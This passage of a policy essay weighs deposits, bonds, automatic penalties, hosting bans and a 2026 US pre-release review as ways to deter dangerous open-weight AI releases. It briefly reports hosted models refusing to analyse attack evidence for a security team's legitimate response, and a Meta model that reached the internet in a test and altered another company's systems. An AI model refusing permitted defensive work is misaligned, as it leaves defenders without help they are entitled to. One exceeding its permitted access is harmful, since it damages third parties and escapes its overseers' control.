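The third row allows for a developer that fears losing its deposit even if it follows the rules, perhaps because a thief leaks the weights. The rules would have to settle who pays for a theft. A developer that lost nothing in a theft could stage one to avoid the penalty. If it always lost the deposit, it would guard its weights very carefully, but it could lose half a billion dollars because of someone else's crime.

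Meta takes in 500 million dollars in less than a day. Z.ai could have paid it from the 5 billion dollars it was raising in September, but a university or a small start-up could not. In *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, Costanza and Cornwell (1992) accept that bonds favour large businesses and call this the desired effect, since a company that cannot bear the cost of possible damage should not pass it on to the public. This answer is reasonable for toxic waste but less comfortable for AI, where many people value open models because they weaken the largest companies. Limiting the deposit to models trained with enormous computing power would at least spare most small developers.

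Costanza and Cornwell also expect a bond to cost little on average, because the money earns interest. But a bond would be expensive for a fast-growing laboratory. If the laboratory could earn 25 per cent a year by investing in its business and the account paid 4 per cent, a 500 million dollar deposit would cost it 105 million dollars a year, even if it never broke a rule.

The developer could instead pay a surety company to guarantee the sum. For American performance bonds, which guarantee that a builder will finish a job, Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee at 1 to 5 per cent, which would be 5 to 25 million dollars here. A bond of this size is plausible, since around 2010 surety executives thought a very large construction project could probably get a billion-dollar one. But a guarantee deters the developer only if the surety can recover its payment from it. A careful surety would demand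 collateral from a developer with few other assets, so the developer would again have to commit its own assets in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, under which investors automatically absorb the losses from a defined disaster. These might compensate victims well, but they shift the loss to investors, and the developer bears it only through the yield it has to offer them.

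Developers would want something in return for posting a deposit. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way to oversee AI agents, caps a company's liability at its bond as long as the company stays within authorized limits. An open-weight developer might similarly agree to post a deposit in exchange for protection from lawsuits over approved releases, though only a developer with substantial assets has much to lose from such lawsuits.

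### Damages agreed between developers

Developers could also promise one another not to publish models above a certain level of capability, and set a sum, known as liquidated damages, that anyone who broke the promise would owe. The other developers would then not have to prove how much harm the release had done.

American courts enforce these clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. This is a problem here because the main victims of a dangerous release would be members of the public who had not signed the contract. The other developers would mostly lose sales to a free competitor. A contract that charged a company 500 million dollars for undercutting its rivals would draw antitrust scrutiny, so the developers would probably need an exemption or a government as a party to the contract.

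Developers would also have to persuade each other to sign a pact. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can agree to act safely and face sanctions if they cheat. The agreement holds only if every party accepts it. If any refuses, those who were willing to commit act unsafely. A single refusal would similarly undermine a pact on weights, because the developer that refused could publish an equally good model.

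Bova, Müller and Harack are more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). They modelled a promise to give away much of any extremely large future profits, and found that firms gain from joining in a wide range of scenarios and rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. But it is easier for a firm to promise away profits that may never arrive than to give up a release that would bring in users next week.

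### Automatic penalties

A supplier of computing power could build the penalty into its contract. A laboratory might pay 500 million dollars in advance, enough to rent about 7,900 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at the November price, and lose the unused balance if it publishes forbidden weights. The supplier would keep the money and could rent the chips to another customer, so it would profit from carrying out the threat. This removes much of the difficulty Schelling identified. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a similar deposit of computing time, which AI agents would forfeit if they broke their contracts.

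However, the laboratory uses up its deposit as it trains. By the time the model is ready, most of the 500 million may be gone, which would remove most of the reason not to release the weights. The contract would have to require a new payment before training ended. It should also give someone other than the supplier the right to enforce the penalty, because a supplier may forgive a good customer.

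A penalty can be fully automated only if records are enough to show that it is due. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund from reserved funds when a service's statements do not match the payment instructions. The holder of a developer's deposit could compare a published file with a digital fingerprint that the developer had registered for its weights. Even a tiny change to the weights would alter the fingerprint, so experts would still have to judge whether two files were essentially the same model. They would also have to decide beforehand which models were too dangerous to publish, because no simple record can show that.

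The United States has tried automatic sanctions for nuclear tests, where the stakes are much higher. A 1994 law required the president to cut off aid, arms sales and loans to any country, other than the established nuclear powers, that exploded a nuclear device, and gave him no power to waive the sanctions. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed them two days later. Pakistan tested on 28 May, despite having seen India sanctioned. In July Congress exempted farm exports, partly to protect sales of American wheat to Pakistan, and by the end of the year it had let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions.

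The threat was believable, but Pakistan cared more about matching India. An AI developer that sees a rival release its weights might reason the same way, though it has far less at stake. The farm exemption also shows that a legislature can undo an automatic sanction as soon as it hurts enough voters. American companies that had built products on a banned model would appeal for an exemption, as the wheat growers did.

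### Barring hosting and commercial use

A government can instead reduce what the developer gains from publishing. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. People mostly download weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the United States can regulate all of these companies.

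If American hosts and business customers accounted for 300 million of the 400 million dollars in the example, a ban would leave the developer with a gain of 100 million. A deposit of 125 million would then be enough to deter the developer. But officials would have to announce the ban before the release.

Critics reply that private copies would survive. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and many other things that criminals still obtain, and that a model available only on the dark web would attract far fewer users. The comparison with guns works for ordinary crime but is weaker for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because a few determined users might be enough and each could make more copies.

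A hosting ban would restrict the largest models most effectively, at least until somebody makes a smaller model that does the same thing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, so most people with a copy would still need a hosting company. The smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

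Foreign hosts are a harder problem, because Alibaba could keep a banned model in its own library and cloud companies outside the United States could run it. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach these companies and wants cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He would also require all developers to pass the review to gain access to the American market, so Chinese developers would risk losing that access if they did not comply.

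### The US review of models before release

The US government created such a review in 2026, but it does not cover open-weight models. On 3 June, President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Officials described it to AI companies on 4 August without publishing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Developers can submit these models for a 30-day review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

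The review is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. Even so, Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* argues that the review may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic, which had to switch off two models nine days after the order, would be unlikely to ignore that risk. But a developer cannot calculate the penalty for skipping the review in advance, because the penalty is unstated and the review is unpublished.

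Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons for the exclusion. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, which makes a safety review largely ineffective, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The first reason is not very convincing, since a reviewer can test a model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did something similar before publishing gpt-oss, when it trained the model to misbehave to see how dangerous it could become.

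MacCarthy finds the exclusion hardest to defend in Meta's case. During a security test, Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense that Meta's plan to publish a newer version's weights could exempt that version from the same testing.

Officials told the companies in August that they were considering adding open models to the framework, Mitchell reported. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as unresolved. Adding open models would do little about Chinese developers. A source told Axios that the system depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which China does not care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

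### How large the penalty should be

Requiring a deposit of 500 million dollars for every release would stop many harmless ones. If the aim is only to make developers consider the harm to others, the expected penalty should equal the expected harm. For a release with 100 million dollars of expected harm and an 80 per cent chance of forfeiture, the deposit should therefore be 125 million dollars. The developer in the example would pay it and publish, which is the correct result if the harm estimate is right.

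In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished between two uses of a penalty, as a price and as a sanction. A price lets people act if they are willing to pay for the harm, and suits cases where officials can measure that harm. A sanction is meant to stop the act, and suits cases where officials are surer of what people should do than of how much harm the act causes. Nobody can measure the harm from a future release well. This favours a sanction for the few models that seem really dangerous, while developers could release the others without putting a deposit at risk.

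Mistakes in the review then become the main drawback. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and the review catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also fails 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It would stop 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 harmless ones. If each dangerous release would do 2 billion dollars of harm and each harmless one would be worth 400 million to the public, the review would prevent 8 billion dollars of harm and lose 3.8 billion in benefits. If each dangerous release would do 500 million dollars of harm instead, the review would prevent only 2 billion and do more harm than good. Developers might also withhold models that would have passed, especially if the standard is as vague as "state of the art".

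### Whom withholding delays

In a paper first published in July 2026 and later revised, Commey examines whether stopping a release is worthwhile. The paper compares keeping a model hosted, giving selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost none. The answer depends on how quickly different people could get an equally useful model elsewhere, whether by theft, distillation or a foreign release.

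The main variables are the rates at which sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders find such a substitute, λ<sub>S</sub> and λ<sub>D</sub>. Each side's average wait is 1 divided by its rate. The model also includes how useful the capability is to each side, misuse by casual attackers, the benefits of wide access, and a one-off cost because nobody can recall the weights. A discount rate, ρ, makes later years count less.

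A group that has to find a substitute can expect λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)] discounted years of access. In Commey's baseline, λ<sub>S</sub> is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, λ<sub>D</sub> is 0.70 for defenders, and ρ is 0.35. Attackers then wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, so withholding the model leaves attackers ahead by about 0.18 discounted years. In general, withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>.

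The response to the July break-in at Hugging Face is a practical example of this. Hosted models refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the security team turned to GLM-5.2.

Withholding weights does not always set defenders back more than attackers, even when defenders would wait longer for a substitute. If attackers would need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders eight months, publishing adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after one year. Casual attackers, who would never steal or distil a model, gain nearly all their capability from publication. At Commey's baseline, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately is nearly as good, and much better than withholding permanently.

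Commey chose these values for illustration and warns against treating the length of the head start as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent and withholding in 18.3 per cent. Withholding's share ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent when Commey narrowed or widened the range of values. Nobody has measured the two rates for real attackers and defenders.

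If a temporary delay is often best, a developer could put down a deposit that it would forfeit for publishing the weights within a year and otherwise recover. This would cost far less than a permanent ban, but the delay helps only if defenders use it to install protection. If they take two years on average to do so and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only 11 per cent of the time.

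### The dispute over blanket bans

Nvidia and Anthropic both opposed a possible American ban on Chinese open models when reports of it appeared in July. Nvidia signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's open letter against broad restrictions. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

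Anthropic did not sign, but published a statement by Dario Amodei saying it had never advocated a ban. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Like Peng, he thought barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

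Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, say closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. This concern is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic design the tests, but it does not show that testing is unnecessary.

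They disagree mainly about when to act. The letter proposes tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a product that its maker can fix or withdraw. Released weights cannot be recalled, so a harm may be demonstrated only after the last chance to prevent it has passed.

Biology provides the strongest case for blocking a release. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Giving defenders the same model would not close that gap, because they would still have to test and manufacture vaccines. In Commey's model, if a capability is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, publishing it can help attackers more than defenders even when attackers would have found a substitute sooner than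 defenders.

Some supporters of open weights accept that a government might have to block such a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, says a block would require clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed this line, but he thought one eventually would.

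The second condition is harder to meet because another developer may soon publish an equally dangerous model. A rule covering every developer able to train such a model could satisfy the condition.

### Developers who post nothing

All these arrangements need either the developer's consent or a government that can compel the developer. Moonshot has no obvious reason to put $500 million in an American account, especially when the US government might keep the money in a dispute over distillation or chips. The US could demand a deposit in return for computing power or access to American customers, but only developers that want those things badly enough would agree. The Chinese government could require a deposit from every laboratory in China but has shown no sign of wanting to. Amodei thinks tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to tests for biological weapons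 because a pandemic would threaten it too.

A developer that never agrees to the arrangement, and that no participating government can compel to join, posts no deposit. If it publishes a model as dangerous as those the participating developers are withholding, they will only have delayed the release of such a model, and will have good reason to ask for their deposits back.
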